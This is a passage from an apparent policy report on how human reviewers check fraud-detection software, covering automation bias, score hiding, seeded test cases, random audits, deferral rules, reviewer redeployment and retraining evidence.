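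Longer explanations don't necessarily solve this problem. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with an AI's advice, and adding an analysis written by a language model made no significant difference to their accuracy or to how often they followed wrong advice. An explanation can also depend on a technical choice that the reviewer never sees. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) found that when software looked for employees who misuse their access, the features it listed for an alert changed with the group of users chosen for comparison. A reviewer who reads that an employee was flagged for working late should at least know whether the employee was compared with day or night staff.

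### Deciding before seeing the score

If seeing a score biases reviewers towards it, the employer can hide the score until they have recorded their own judgment. Reviewers then have to look at the evidence, and the employer can compare their independent judgment with the final one.

The score can still influence people who record their own view first. In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists judged every image unaided before seeing the AI's estimate, and their final answers still moved an average of 51% of the way towards it. Some people in the aircraft experiment also switched to a wrong answer after giving their own. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice from the start, so neither can show how many errors deciding first prevents.

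*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares two kinds of help. Some participants received a recommendation, while others received evidence bearing on the possible answers and had to reach their own conclusion. Both groups were equally good at telling the cases apart, but recommendations made people more inclined to answer yes. In fraud review, a similar shift could lead to more wrongful rejections and fewer missed frauds. However, each participant judged only 20 cases, so the result needs repeating on a larger scale.

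Making people work through a decision in steps can also backfire. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), a step-by-step procedure made people agree with the AI less often, but they also rejected more of its good advice. Those who thought harder about the intermediate steps made better use of the AI. The benefit seems to come from the thinking, and adding steps to a form doesn't guarantee that people will think harder.

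The merchant's experiment gives some idea of the drawbacks of withholding the score. Analysts without it took 28 seconds longer per order and rejected more orders from honest customers. About four-fifths of the extra time came from escalating more orders, because each escalation counted as ten minutes of a senior analyst's work. At least some of that time was useful, since escalation usually leads to the right answer. Analysts who saw the score after recording a first view might escalate less and reverse some of the wrongful rejections, but the experiment did not test this.

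A bank could limit the cost by hiding scores on only a random sample of alerts. The reviewer would still know that the software flagged the case, which is itself a hint. Mixing in some cases that the software did not flag would make the first judgment more independent and help the bank find what its software misses.

### Warnings about errors and responsibility

Reviewers check less when they expect a system to be right, so telling them about its mistakes should make them check more. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a hiring experiment. Participants chose applicants using a dashboard that analysed applications and recommended candidates. Some received general information about the system, some were told it could make errors, and others were told they were responsible for the decision.

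People who learned about possible errors checked the recommendations more intensively, but those reminded of their responsibility did not. Participants who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants, but this is a correlation, and conscientious people may be better at both.

Earlier experiments suggest that a warning may not be enough. Pilots acted on a false fire alarm despite a reminder, and professionals in the European Commission's experiment followed a biased AI as readily as a fair one despite a warning. Reviewers who get only a general warning know that something may be wrong but not where to look.

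More specific training may work better. A Child Benefit officer who knows that people from Belfast often fly home through Dublin has a reason to doubt one kind of flag and a way to check it. But somebody has to discover the error before staff can be trained to catch it, and the training goes out of date when the software or the fraudsters' methods change. The hiring experiment tested a short instruction given just before the task, so it can't show whether the effect of a yearly training course would last until the next one.

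The weak result for responsibility matches the cockpit experiment on accountability. Telling reviewers that the decision is theirs gives them no more evidence or time. An employer that wants to hold them accountable would do better to check a sample of both their confirmations and their clearances, so that they can't avoid scrutiny by favoring one or the other.

### Seeded cases

Airports test their baggage screeners during ordinary work. Software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener decides whether to stop the bag, then sees a message that the threat was artificial. Managers learn how often each screener misses a threat, and screeners get practice at finding objects they might otherwise never see.

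A fraud team can do the same by placing old cases with known answers in the queue. These should include both real frauds and legitimate cases that look suspicious, so that the team can calculate directly how well each reviewer tells them apart. If all the cases were frauds, a reviewer who confirmed every flag without reading the case would get a perfect score.

The number of seeded cases limits what a manager can conclude. If a reviewer misses 10 of 50 seeded frauds, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 10% to 34%. If the reviewer misses 40 of 200, the interval narrows to 15% to 26%. Comparing individual reviewers therefore takes many seeded cases, though a team's pooled results become useful much sooner.

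Seeding also makes fraud more common in the queue, which should counteract the tendency to miss rare targets. But it can lead reviewers to reject too many orders. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 orders are fraudulent, so that, as before, an analyst should reject an order only if the evidence is at least about 13 times more likely to appear in a fraudulent order than in an honest one. If the merchant adds 50 seeded frauds, 70 of the 1,050 orders will be fraudulent, and an analyst who adapts to this mix will lower that threshold to about 3.7. The analyst will catch more real fraud, but will also turn away more honest customers than the costs justify. Adding honest test cases in the true proportion would avoid this, but 50 seeded frauds would then require 2,450 honest cases.

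The mammogram study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe used the same method to measure misses but didn't test whether seeding improves radiologists' performance. The experiments with fraud analysts didn't test seeding either, so the prediction that it would help them comes from research on visual search.

Test cases also cause practical problems. Reviewers may recognise a test case from an old date or a customer who doesn't exist, and then take care only with the tests. Catching old frauds is weak evidence that reviewers would catch a new scam. The organisation also has to remove each test case before anyone blocks a real card or reports a real customer because of it.

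### Repetition and invisible results

Most of these experiments lasted hours, whereas a reviewer may do the job for years. Faas and colleagues followed their eight university tutors for three months, through twelve weekly meetings, two workshops and four questionnaires. Checking an AI assistant's conversations with students is very different from accusing someone of fraud, but both involve reading case after case and looking for mistakes.

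The tutors managed the workload and had enough freedom in how they did it. They mainly complained that the task was repetitive and that they couldn't see whether their corrections changed anything. One said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They also lacked a shared idea of what the assistant should do, and one tutor marked opposite behaviors as problems in different conversations.

After two months, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, share them with colleagues and message students. They also received comments on their feedback, and the researchers revised the assistant's instructions once to reflect what the tutors had said. The filter made the work more interesting, and sharing cases gave the tutors a sense of community. All but one tutor rated their sense of mastery higher afterwards. But the tutors still didn't know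 whether their corrections mattered, because most had no visible effect.

To supply that information, somebody had to act on the corrections and report back, which a better screen could not do. The study had no control group and did not measure whether happier tutors caught more errors, so it is mainly useful for showing which complaints remained after the redesign.

For fraud reviewers, the equivalent would be learning what happened to their cases and whether an error they reported led to a change in the software. The merchant's analysts said they normally get periodic feedback on their overall results and on particular mistakes. Such feedback can mislead if it comes only from customer disputes, because analysts who hear only about missed fraud will learn to reject more. Adding the results of appeals and randomly chosen second reviews would make the feedback more balanced.

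A fraud team would need to use the filter carefully. Letting reviewers choose interesting cases may relieve boredom, but it also lets them leave difficult or tedious ones to others and makes their results hard to compare. The team could let reviewers choose some of their cases and assign the rest at random.

### Sending reviewers the cases where they help most

The merchant already limits its analysts' work by sending them only orders with middling scores. These are the orders the model classifies with the least certainty. A person may be just as uncertain about them, in which case the review takes time and adds little.

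Learning to defer is a way of assigning each case to either the model or a human reviewer. The system estimates how serious each one's mistakes would be on that case, then gives the case to whichever is expected to do better. Mozannar and Sontag published a method in 2020 for training the model and the rule for handing over cases together, so that the model can be fitted to the cases it will keep.

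When staff time is limited, the system also has to consider how long each review takes. A simple version is

benefit of review = expected cost of the model's decision − expected cost of the reviewer's decision

send the case to a person if benefit / minutes needed > τ

where the organisation sets τ just high enough for the selected cases to fit the available time. Suppose that a team has 500 minutes and 100 cases of each of these kinds:

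| Reason for the flag | Cost if the model decides | Cost if a person decides | Benefit | Minutes | Benefit per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New device | $10 | $4 | $6 | 1 | $6.00 |
| Unusual delivery address | $20 | $8 | $12 | 4 | $3.00 |
| Possible deception of the payer | $30 | $28 | $2 | 6 | $0.33 |

The team should review all the new devices and all the unusual addresses, which takes exactly 500 minutes and saves $1,800. If it instead started with the cases on which the model does worst, it would review 83 possible deceptions and save $166. In this example, those payments are almost as hard for the reviewer as for the model. A phone call to the payer might make them easier to judge, and the estimates would then have to change.

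The method needs a record of how well people judge each kind of case, including cases whose true outcome is hard to discover. If it learns from careless closures like those in the bank cases, it will misestimate the accuracy of both the model and the reviewers. The estimates also become outdated when experienced staff leave. Had HMRC used such a system for Child Benefit, estimates based on the pilot's officers would have been wrong for the temporary staff who replaced them.

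Sending people a selected set of cases can also change how they behave. If the model handles the obviously honest cases, fraud becomes more common in the remaining queue, which should make reviewers less likely to dismiss it. But the remaining cases are all difficult, so a time limit based on the old mixture will be too short. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, which supports dividing the work. But they compared different experiments, and those with a division of labour may have differed in other ways.

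### Random checks on the cases nobody reviews

Automating a group of cases removes the person who might have noticed that the software was getting them wrong. Disputes and complaints reveal only some of the mistakes. Checking only the cases that look suspicious misses the errors that matter most here, because those look normal.

Reviewers can use a random sample to estimate how many errors a whole group of decisions contains, because every case has a known chance of selection. Suppose that software approves 10,000 payments and investigators check a random 200, of which three turn out to be fraudulent. The best estimate is that 1.5% of all the payments, or about 150, are fraudulent. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 30 to 430, but it applies to all 10,000 payments. If the investigators had instead picked 200 payments that looked suspicious and found three frauds, they could infer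 almost nothing about the other 9,800. U.S. Bank's samples from below its alert cut-off were valuable for this reason, but the bank stopped taking them.

Deng makes random checks a condition of automation. Software may decide a group of cases alone only while recent audits support it, and otherwise the cases go back to people. The test is

upper estimate of the error rate + allowed change per day × average age of the audits ≤ risk limit

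The upper estimate allows for chance variation in the sample. The true outcome of an audited case may take weeks to emerge, so the middle term allows for changes in fraud since the audits. Deng proves that past evidence can't guarantee anything about the present unless we assume a limit on how fast things can change. Without that limit, the same scores and old results could occur whether every automatic decision today is right or every one is wrong.

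One example uses public data on online payments and a rule that no more than 2% of automatically approved payments may be fraudulent. The available audits covered 6,643 payments with low scores and found 85 frauds, or 1.3%, with an upper estimate of 1.906%. With no allowance for change, the software could therefore approve such payments, and that day it approved 2,777 of 3,267. People reviewed the other 490 and audited 308 of the approved ones, so they still examined 24% of all payments. Of the approved payments, 1.5% were later found to be fraudulent, which was within the limit.

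This cut-off passed the test by a very thin margin. The audits were 15 days old on average, and the cut-off would have failed if the organisation had allowed for the fraud rate to rise by more than about 0.006 percentage points a day. Across the whole test period, the software could decide 84% of payments with no allowance for change, but only 5% with an allowance of 0.05 points a day. The result therefore depends mostly on an allowance that the organisation has to choose by judgment.

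Strict limits also require a lot of audits. Even if the auditors find no errors at all, a single test at 95% confidence takes

number of audits ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − risk limit)

This comes to 149 audits for a limit of 2% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. Deng's own requirement is higher because the system repeats the test over time and for many possible cut-offs, and each test adds another chance of error.

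More auditing can reduce the total work for people. In the online-payment data, with outcomes arriving after three days, people examined 27.0% of payments in total when 5% were audited. Auditing 10% reduced the total to 23.2% because the extra evidence allowed the software to decide more cases. At 30%, the audits themselves added so much work that the total rose to 37.6%.

Deng simulated the audits using data with known answers. But real auditors make mistakes, and the merchant's analysts caught only about half the frauds they reviewed. If auditors miss half the fraud in a sample, a true rate of 3% will look like 1.5%, and the system will approve payments that break a 2% limit. The audits therefore need more time and better evidence than an ordinary review. The limit also applies to the share of cases that are fraudulent, not the money involved, so a group can pass the test even if its few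 frauds are unusually large.

### When adding a person helps

Gaube and colleagues distinguish between people who take over when a system fails, people who catch its errors, and people who, working with the system, do better than either would alone. The last is the hardest to achieve. An earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments to find out how often people and systems achieve it. They measured differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared.

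People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination gained 0.46 when people were better than the AI and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the losses were in decision tasks, while combinations did well at creating content. It also reports that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction.

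Results were similar in the newer analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 54 experiments, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself, and removing unusual results reduced it to 0.20. Results varied enormously between experiments, so neither average can be used to predict how a particular fraud team will perform. The 2024 analysis is probably the better guide to fraud scores, because it dealt mainly with older kinds of AI, and the newer one excludes simple predictive models.

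Arithmetic explains much of this pattern. Let e be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, c the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong decision, and s the chance that the reviewer spoils a right one. Adding the reviewer increases the number of correct decisions only if

e·c > (1 − e)·s, or c / s > (1 − e) / e

If the system is wrong 20% of the time, a reviewer reduces errors overall only if they are more than four times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one. If it is wrong 2% of the time, they have to be more than 49 times as likely. A reviewer who reduced errors with the old software can therefore add errors to a more accurate system, even if their skill hasn't changed.

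People can pass this test if they have information that the system lacks and use it well. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own findings. People don't necessarily help with unfamiliar cases either. *Confirmation bias* describes experiments on three difficult tasks in which people and AI together did no better than the AI alone, even on cases unlike those the AI had learned from.

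Whether analysts do better than automatic approval can depend on the cost of each kind of mistake. If the merchant automatically approved every order in its review band, 15% of the decisions would be wrong, so analysts would have to be 5.7 times as likely to reject a fraud as an honest order to improve accuracy. With the score on screen, they were only about 4.1 times as likely. But under the merchant's cost estimates, the required ratio falls to 1.5 if orders are of equal value. By that standard the analysts were well worth having, although the experiment did not test whether a single cut-off score within the band would have saved the merchant as much without them.

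## Moving reviewers to other work

An employer whose reviewers rarely improve on the software's decisions may get more from them in a different job. Moving them ends the old check and starts new work, and both affect the number of wrong decisions:

wrong decisions after the move = wrong decisions before + mistakes the old check corrected − mistakes the old check introduced − mistakes the new work prevents

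A reviewer who upheld every flag unread neither corrected nor introduced mistakes, so ending that check doesn't change the decisions. For other reviewers, the result depends on what happens to a flag that nobody opens. If the flag lapses, as Merrill Lynch's low-scoring alerts did, real fraud may get through. If the flag has already stopped an honest claimant's benefits, the claimant goes without the money.

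The jobs that reviewers might move into differ mainly in what the organisation can learn from them. The mechanisms are plausible, but most are inferred from how the work is done, not from measured effects.

### Investigating fewer cases in depth

A reviewer with five minutes per flag mostly rereads the data that produced the score. An investigator with an hour can trace money through other accounts, check whether a company exists at its stated address, or ask branch staff what they know about the customer. These facts can show that the score is wrong because it doesn't reflect them. The online merchant's senior analysts do this kind of work on escalated orders.

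When an organisation investigates fewer flags, nobody opens the ones further down the list. If those flags lapse, any fraud among them succeeds, and fraudsters may learn what kind of behaviour scores low. If the flags stand, innocent people lose money without anyone having looked at their cases. The organisation should therefore drop the flags it doesn't investigate instead of acting on them. It should also track how long people wait, because an honest customer whose account is frozen for a week is worse off than one whose account is frozen for a day.

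### Contacting the people flagged

Talking to people can reveal facts that are in no database. A traveller can explain that a trip was cancelled, and a customer about to send money to a fraudster can describe the phone call that prompted the payment. Such contact led Michigan's agency to reverse some of its fraud findings.

People who have committed fraud can lie, so staff still have to verify what they hear. Some honest people won't answer at all, and an employer that treats silence as guilt will repeat Michigan's mistake. At banks, a clumsy question could also prompt a money launderer to move the money.

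If staff stop checking records in order to make calls, flagged people lose a protection that required nothing from them, such as HMRC's early payroll check. Calling all 5,850 people flagged in the earlier benefit claims example would also take 975 hours of staff time, at ten minutes a call. It makes more sense to check the records first and call the people whose cases remain unclear.

### Handling appeals

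An appeal brings in evidence from the person with the strongest reason to find the mistake. But it helps only people who appeal:

share of wrongful penalties corrected = share of those people who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed

A good appeals team can protect fewer people than a mediocre check before the penalty. For example, if a quarter of wrongly penalised people appeal and 80% of them win (both figures are invented), the organisation corrects 20% of its wrongful penalties. HMRC's payroll check cleared 27% of the eligible parents in the pilot, and none of those parents lost a payment while they waited.

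Appeals also reveal nothing about missed fraud, since nobody appeals against a decision in their favour. If a bank or agency moved all its reviewers to appeals, it would hear mostly about false accusations, and its managers might conclude that the software was too strict, whether or not it was. A former reviewer may also be reluctant to reverse a flag that they or a close colleague confirmed.

### Auditing samples and correcting the model

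An auditor who discovers why the software wrongly flagged a case may be able to prevent the same mistake in every later case, while a reviewer who overturns the flag helps one person. Auditors can also check a random sample, which can include cases that the software never flagged.

Suppose a faulty rule produces 50 false flags a day, and reviewers catch 40% of them. That leaves 30 wrongful decisions a day for as long as the rule remains. If the reviewers become auditors instead, all 50 false flags stand each day until somebody finds and fixes the rule. If this takes ten days, 500 people suffer a wrongful decision, and then the errors stop. Reviewers would have let through more than 500 by the 17th day, so from then on the audit has the better record. The audit does much worse in this comparison if the auditors need two months to find the fault or lack the power to change the software.

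A later fix doesn't help the 500 people unless the organisation reopens their cases. The British regulator's draft guidance doesn't count spot checks as human involvement, so an employer that moved all its reviewers from checking each decision to spot-checking would also have to give people the safeguards for automated decisions.

Auditors can also supply the up-to-date accuracy figures that learning to defer depends on.

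### Leaving fraud work altogether

A reviewer who moves to customer service or to processing new claims adds no information about whether the flags are correct. If the reviewer was effective, errors rise. In the earlier example of 1,000 flags, 100 more innocent people would face a penalty without Reviewer B. But if the reviewer upheld every flag, the employer gains a worker for other tasks without losing any protection against errors.

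Override rates don't measure everything an employer may lose by moving reviewers to other work. If the Michigan employees who warned about the automatic fraud findings had been processing new claims instead, the warning might have come later or not at all.

The employer also loses a reserve of experienced staff. In theory, redeployed staff are easier to call back than laid-off staff, but their new managers have to release them, and they may not be available in time, as HMRC found with its tax-credits staff.

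### Ten reviewers and 1,000 alerts

A simple comparison shows how moving some reviewers could either reduce or increase missed fraud. The numbers are assumed, but the workload matches that of the Texas bank's analysts. Ten staff, working eight hours each, have a total of 4,800 minutes to review a day's 1,000 alerts, of which 20 are actual fraud.

If the staff review every alert, they have 4.8 minutes for each. Suppose they catch 40% of the real ones, which is eight. Alternatively, the bank keeps six staff on alerts and gives the other four different work. The six have 2,880 minutes, enough to spend 12 minutes on each of 240 alerts. They review the 200 with the highest scores and a random 40 of the remaining 800. Suppose the extra time lets them catch 70% of the real ones they open.

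| | Review everything | Top 200 and a random 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff on alerts | 10 | 6 |
| Alerts opened | 1,000 | 240 |
| Minutes per alert | 4.8 | 12 |
| Real alerts among those opened | 20 | About 18 |
| Share of these caught | 40% | 70% |
| Real alerts found | 8 | About 12.6 |

If the top 200 contain 18 of the 20 real alerts, as in the second column, the smaller team finds over 50% more fraud and four people are free for other work.

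The gain, however, comes from choosing the alerts by score and spending longer on each, rather than from moving the four people. The bank could do the same with all ten staff. The extra four could open another 160 alerts at 12 minutes each, but only two real alerts lie outside the top 200, so they could find at most 1.4 more on average. Moving them loses so few real alerts because the score ranks the alerts so well.

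The result does not depend heavily on the assumed catch rate. If 12 minutes of review were no better than 4.8 and the six staff still caught only 40%, they would find about 7.2 real alerts a day instead of 8. The bank would miss fewer than one additional real alert a day and would still have freed 40% of its team for other work.

The result depends much more on the ranking. If the top 200 contain h real alerts, the team finds 0.7 × h among them. To find at least eight there, it needs 12 real alerts, because 11 would yield only 7.7. The random sample adds a little:

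real alerts found = 0.7 × h + 0.7 × (20 − h) × 40 / 800

With h = 11, the sample contributes about 0.3 on average, so the two arrangements perform equally well. If h is 10 or less, the change makes performance worse.

These figures cover only missed fraud. About 758 of the 760 alerts that nobody opens concern legitimate customers, and closing those alerts spares them an unnecessary investigation. Freezing all the accounts instead would harm hundreds of honest people a day to find four or five more frauds.

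### Why a sample of 40 would rarely reveal a bad ranking

The bank uses the 40 random alerts to check whether the score is missing fraud. But real alerts are so rare that a sample of 40 usually contains none, and investigators catch only 70% of the ones that do appear.

| Real alerts in the top 200 | Found by the six staff, on average | Chance that they find none in the random 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 12.7 | 93% |
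| 14 | 10.0 | 81% |
| 11 | 8.0 | 72% |
| 8 | 6.0 | 65% |
| 4 | 3.4 | 56% |

In the last row, the score is no better than chance. The top 200 contain four real alerts, as many as the bank would expect from choosing 200 at random. The team finds fewer than half as many frauds as before, yet its sample still turns up nothing on most days. A manager therefore can't conclude from an empty sample that the ranking works.

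Finding one real alert isn't decisive either, since it happens on 7% of days even when the ranking is excellent. When h is 11, nine real alerts are left among the lower 800, and the team would have to open about 320 of those 800 in one day to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 12 minutes each, that would take eight people a full day, and the bank had freed only half that many.

Pooling the samples takes less work. Over 20 working days the team opens 800 random alerts. It should find one or two real ones if the top 200 usually hold 18, and about six if they usually hold 11, which is enough to tell the two cases apart most of the time. But the bank has to wait a month, and it may be missing fraud it used to catch. If the top 200 held only eight, it would miss about 40 more real alerts in that month than under the old arrangement. It could avoid this by taking a large sample before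 it moves anyone. For instance, all ten staff could spend a few weeks investigating random alerts from the lower 800 while somebody else covers the top 200.

The ranking may also get worse after the move, because a small sample of low-scoring alerts gives the bank few examples of new kinds of fraud to retrain the software with.

### Staff who audit and alter the software

Some organisations have moved people from producing decisions to checking and correcting the system that produces them. In *Augmenting the algorithm*, Grønsund and Aanestad (2020) followed an organisation in international maritime trade for two years while it introduced an algorithm for analysis and prediction. The staff took on new work instead of simply being replaced. They audited the algorithm by establishing the correct answers and comparing its output with them. They also altered the algorithm and the way the organisation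 collected its data.

This differs from approving outputs one at a time, because an auditor who has to establish the correct answer can't start by assuming the software is right. The power to change the data also matters. HMRC's reviewers could have spent years correcting flags on families who came home by ferry, but adding ferry journeys to the travel data deals with many of those cases at once.

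The Danish Business Authority, which registers companies and looks for fraud among them, set up a machine-learning team in 2017. *Challenges of Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box AI Systems* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with the authority's staff between 2018 and 2020. One of the authority's models uses the business register, annual reports and tax reports to estimate the chance that a newly registered company is fraudulent. Caseworkers receive these estimates, and none of the authority's models makes a final decision about a citizen or company.

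The caseworkers also have some control over the models. Domain experts helped the data scientists label documents for training and testing. Caseworkers can change the score at which the company model raises a flag, and staff can "mute" a model, which stops its output from reaching them. A team leader said this control had done a lot to make staff accept the technology.

Reviewers who control the threshold can put their experience to use. If a certain score produces only false flags, they can raise the threshold instead of clearing the same kind of case every day. But a team with too much work could also raise it to shorten the queue, as U.S. Bank did with its caps. A data scientist at the authority described a similar trade-off in choosing how to judge a model, because catching more fraudulent companies would probably add to the caseworkers' work.

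Another of the authority's models checks whether a company's founding documents are signed. Caseworkers review the documents that the model flags as incomplete or classifies with low confidence. This saves time and protects honest applicants from wrongful rejection, but it misses documents that the model wrongly accepts with high confidence. During testing, somebody found that the model accepted a picture of a wooden toy animal as a signed document. Caseworkers who saw only rejections and doubtful cases might never have found this mistake. The authority added a filter that first checks whether the image shows a document.

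The authority's experience also shows why auditing has to continue. One caseworker recalled that many bakeries had once committed fraud, but the people behind them later moved on to flowers or computers, so looking for bakeries became pointless. The authority deliberately uses models that don't learn from new cases by themselves, because their behaviour is easier to explain and control. Such a model will keep flagging bakeries until someone notices the change and retrains it.

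*X-RAI* (Nagbøl and Müller, 2020) describes the authority's procedure for checking its models. Before a model goes into use, its owners set a date for the first evaluation, decide who will take part, and state what would count as failure. For the evaluation, the caseworker who would normally do the model's task grades a set of its outputs. Caseworkers, data scientists and others then meet to decide whether to keep the model, retrain it or shut it down. The form for the meeting includes the history of the threshold and the reason for any change, which should make it harder to raise the threshold quietly to save work.

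By 2020 the authority had tried parts of the procedure on nine models, but had used the evaluation form only five times, on three of them. It made the procedure compulsory for all models the team develops. *The Danish Business Authority's Approach to the Ongoing Evaluation of AI Systems* (Krancher, Nagbøl and Müller, 2025) presents the authority's methods as an example for other organisations, because a system that works well at first can become less accurate or more biased as the world changes.

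The procedure needs someone who can do the task without the model, so it is vulnerable to the loss of practice that Bainbridge described. An organisation that wants to keep this kind of audit may have to leave some ordinary cases for people to decide, even if the software could handle them.

The 2020 studies show that such roles are workable, but not how many mistakes the roles prevent, because neither study gives error rates from before and after the staff's work changed. The researchers also had ties to the authority. Nagbøl was doing a doctorate in collaboration with it, and the authority paid 956,657 Danish kroner towards the project that produced the 2025 study, according to the IT University of Copenhagen.

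### Accountants who spent less time on data entry

Accountants who used AI moved about 8.5% of their time from routine data entry to work such as quality assurance and communicating with clients, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*. That is about three and a half hours in a 40-hour week. They also finished monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner and kept records that were 12% more detailed. For these findings, Chloe Xie of MIT and Jung Ho Choi of Stanford studied 79 small and medium-sized firms and surveyed 277 accountants.

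More detailed records aren't evidence of fewer errors. An accountant can divide "payroll" into bonuses and benefits and still put a payment in the wrong category. The firms that adopted AI may also have been better run to begin with, and the researchers' partner in the study sells the software.

The accounting software attaches a confidence score to each suggestion, which should help people see where to look. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff*, reports that senior accountants stepped in when the confidence was low, while junior staff more often accepted suggestions the software had marked as uncertain. Giving people more time for quality assurance therefore won't help much if they don't know what to do with a doubtful case.

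An employer will probably find it easiest to move its most experienced reviewers, because other departments want them. If the difference among accountants also holds for fraud reviewers, those who stay would be the ones most likely to agree with the software. In the comparison with 1,000 alerts, the six remaining reviewers might then catch much less than 70%.

Time savings don't necessarily change people's jobs. In *From Exposure to Adoption*, Henseke (2026) analysed a survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries and found no clear effect of AI adoption on whether workers reported losing old tasks or gaining new ones. The interviews took place in 2024, mostly in the first half, when only 12% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, so the effect may well be larger now. Henseke also cites Danish research by Humlum and Vestergaard, in which about 8% of chatbot users reported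 entirely new tasks. The share was 17% in workplaces where the employer actively promoted AI. In an experiment by Dillon and colleagues, an AI assistant reduced the time people spent on email but didn't change their mix of tasks. An employer that wants former reviewers to investigate cases or audit the software will probably have to assign them that work explicitly.

None of these studies compares fraud reviewers who stayed in their job with reviewers who moved to a new one. HMRC's two exercises come closest among the cases described earlier, but its temporary staff were new to the work, and the process changed at the same time.

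A bank could make the comparison itself by dividing similar alerts at random between a team that reviews everything and a smaller team that investigates only some of them. In the example with 1,000 alerts, the first team would catch 40% of the real ones and the second about 63%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, the bank would need about 70 real alerts in each half, or about 7,000 alerts in total, which would take seven days to collect. Learning which alerts were real would be harder, since neither team finds them all. Seeding each half with about 70 known frauds would be much easier, but the bank would have to mix them realistically through the high and low scores for the test to be fair to the second team.

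### A simulation of 10,000 redesigned public-sector jobs

Employers might ask an AI system to plan the new jobs. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026) tested what such a system would propose. They collected 283,484 job adverts from the British Civil Service and had eight AI models estimate how much of each listed task current AI could do. They then selected 10,000 jobs in which AI could do much of the work but some tasks still needed a person.

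A language model received each job's description and list of tasks. It removed the tasks it classified as ones AI could now perform, replaced each with a new one, and proposed further work if this left time free. It altered 96% of the jobs, but removed only 12% of their original tasks. About two-thirds of the replacements explicitly involved reviewing, validating or checking AI output.

| Share of working time | Before | After |
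|---|---|---|
| Administration | 30.0% | 24.6% |
| Assurance (checking work) | 8.7% | 14.5% |
| Analysis and reporting | 13.8% | 13.5% |
| Enquiries | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| Casework | 7.6% | 8.1% |

In a 37-hour week, time spent on assurance would rise from about 3.2 hours to 5.4. Time spent on casework and enquiries hardly changed, and this would include much of the investigation and contact that might improve fraud decisions.

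The model mostly proposed filling the free time with keeping trackers, writing regular summaries and sampling cases for quality checks. AI could do more of this extra work than of the tasks the person had kept, so the new duties might be automated next. When Ledingham and colleagues told the model to choose extra work that AI couldn't already do well, the share involving direct contact with people rose from about 23% to 44%, but the extra work took up only about 3% of total working time.

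A benefit agency that retrained its fraud reviewers without much thought could end up having them check the output of a different AI system. They would face the same problems, including time pressure, rare errors and a finished answer on the screen. The agency would count them as redeployed, although they would still be rubber-stamping automated decisions in another department.

The results describe what a language model suggested in a single run, and no manager or employee tested the new jobs. The working times are estimates based on Ledingham and colleagues' assumption that each task in an advert takes three-quarters as long as the one before it, and adverts tend to leave out routine work. The rise in assurance is therefore better evidence of what a language model tends to suggest than of how the Civil Service will change.

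In a second exercise, the model redesigned 80 teams, each of which had to lose one post. It never removed a senior post. Junior posts fell by 13.6% and middle-ranking ones by 6.7%, while senior posts rose by 1.5%. The model's most common reasons were that the job carried little authority to make decisions or overlapped with a colleague's. Many fraud reviewers' jobs would fit that description. But Ledingham and colleagues point out that cutting junior jobs could erode the experience people need to oversee AI.

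Real cuts may involve even less planning. In 2026, 74% of the people who left the Civil Service resigned or retired, so Ledingham and colleagues expect it to shrink mainly by not replacing leavers. A review team can lose four of its ten members this way without anyone deciding which alerts the other six should stop opening.

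## How well retraining works for staff and employers

Some of the best evidence on retraining concerns people who had already lost their jobs. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) studied whether training helps people whose old jobs consisted largely of tasks that AI could do. They used records of more than 1.6 million periods of training between 2012 and 2023 from the main public training programme in the United States. Many of these trainees had been customer service representatives, cashiers or office clerks.

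### What the American records show

Comparing people's earnings before and after training would exaggerate the benefit, because people often enrol just after their pay has fallen, and it would have partly recovered anyway. Hyman and colleagues therefore matched each trainee with a similar person who had received only job-search help. Both had to have left the programme in the same year and come from the same broad group of occupations, with similar exposure to AI. The researchers also chose the closest match on age, sex, education, location and several other characteristics.

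return to training = trainee's earnings afterwards − matched person's earnings afterwards

Suppose a trainee's quarterly earnings rise from $7,000 to $10,000, while the matched person's rise from $7,000 to $8,500. Only $1,500 of the trainee's $3,000 gain counts as a return to training.

On this measure, trainees from AI-exposed jobs gained about $1,470 a quarter in 2010 dollars, which put their earnings roughly 14% above those of their matches. Trainees from less exposed jobs gained more. Trainees and their matches had earned similar amounts before the programme, even though the researchers had not matched them on earnings, which makes the result more credible. Caseworkers also helped decide who could train, so selection didn't depend only on how keen people were. But the trainees may still have been more determined than their matches, and the records cover only the first three quarters after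 they left the programme. Because many records lacked occupation codes, the main analysis used about 108,000 of the 1.6 million periods of training.

The best-known result is a 29% penalty for people who trained for AI-intensive work. They gained about $1,040 a quarter, compared with an average of $1,470 for everyone who trained after leaving an exposed job. In the study, an AI-intensive job is one with many tasks that AI could do, so a cashier who trains as an office clerk counts as training for AI-intensive work. The result is therefore not a warning against learning to use AI. The $1,470 average also includes people who trained for another exposed job, so the 29% isn't a clean comparison between training for AI-intensive work and training for other work.

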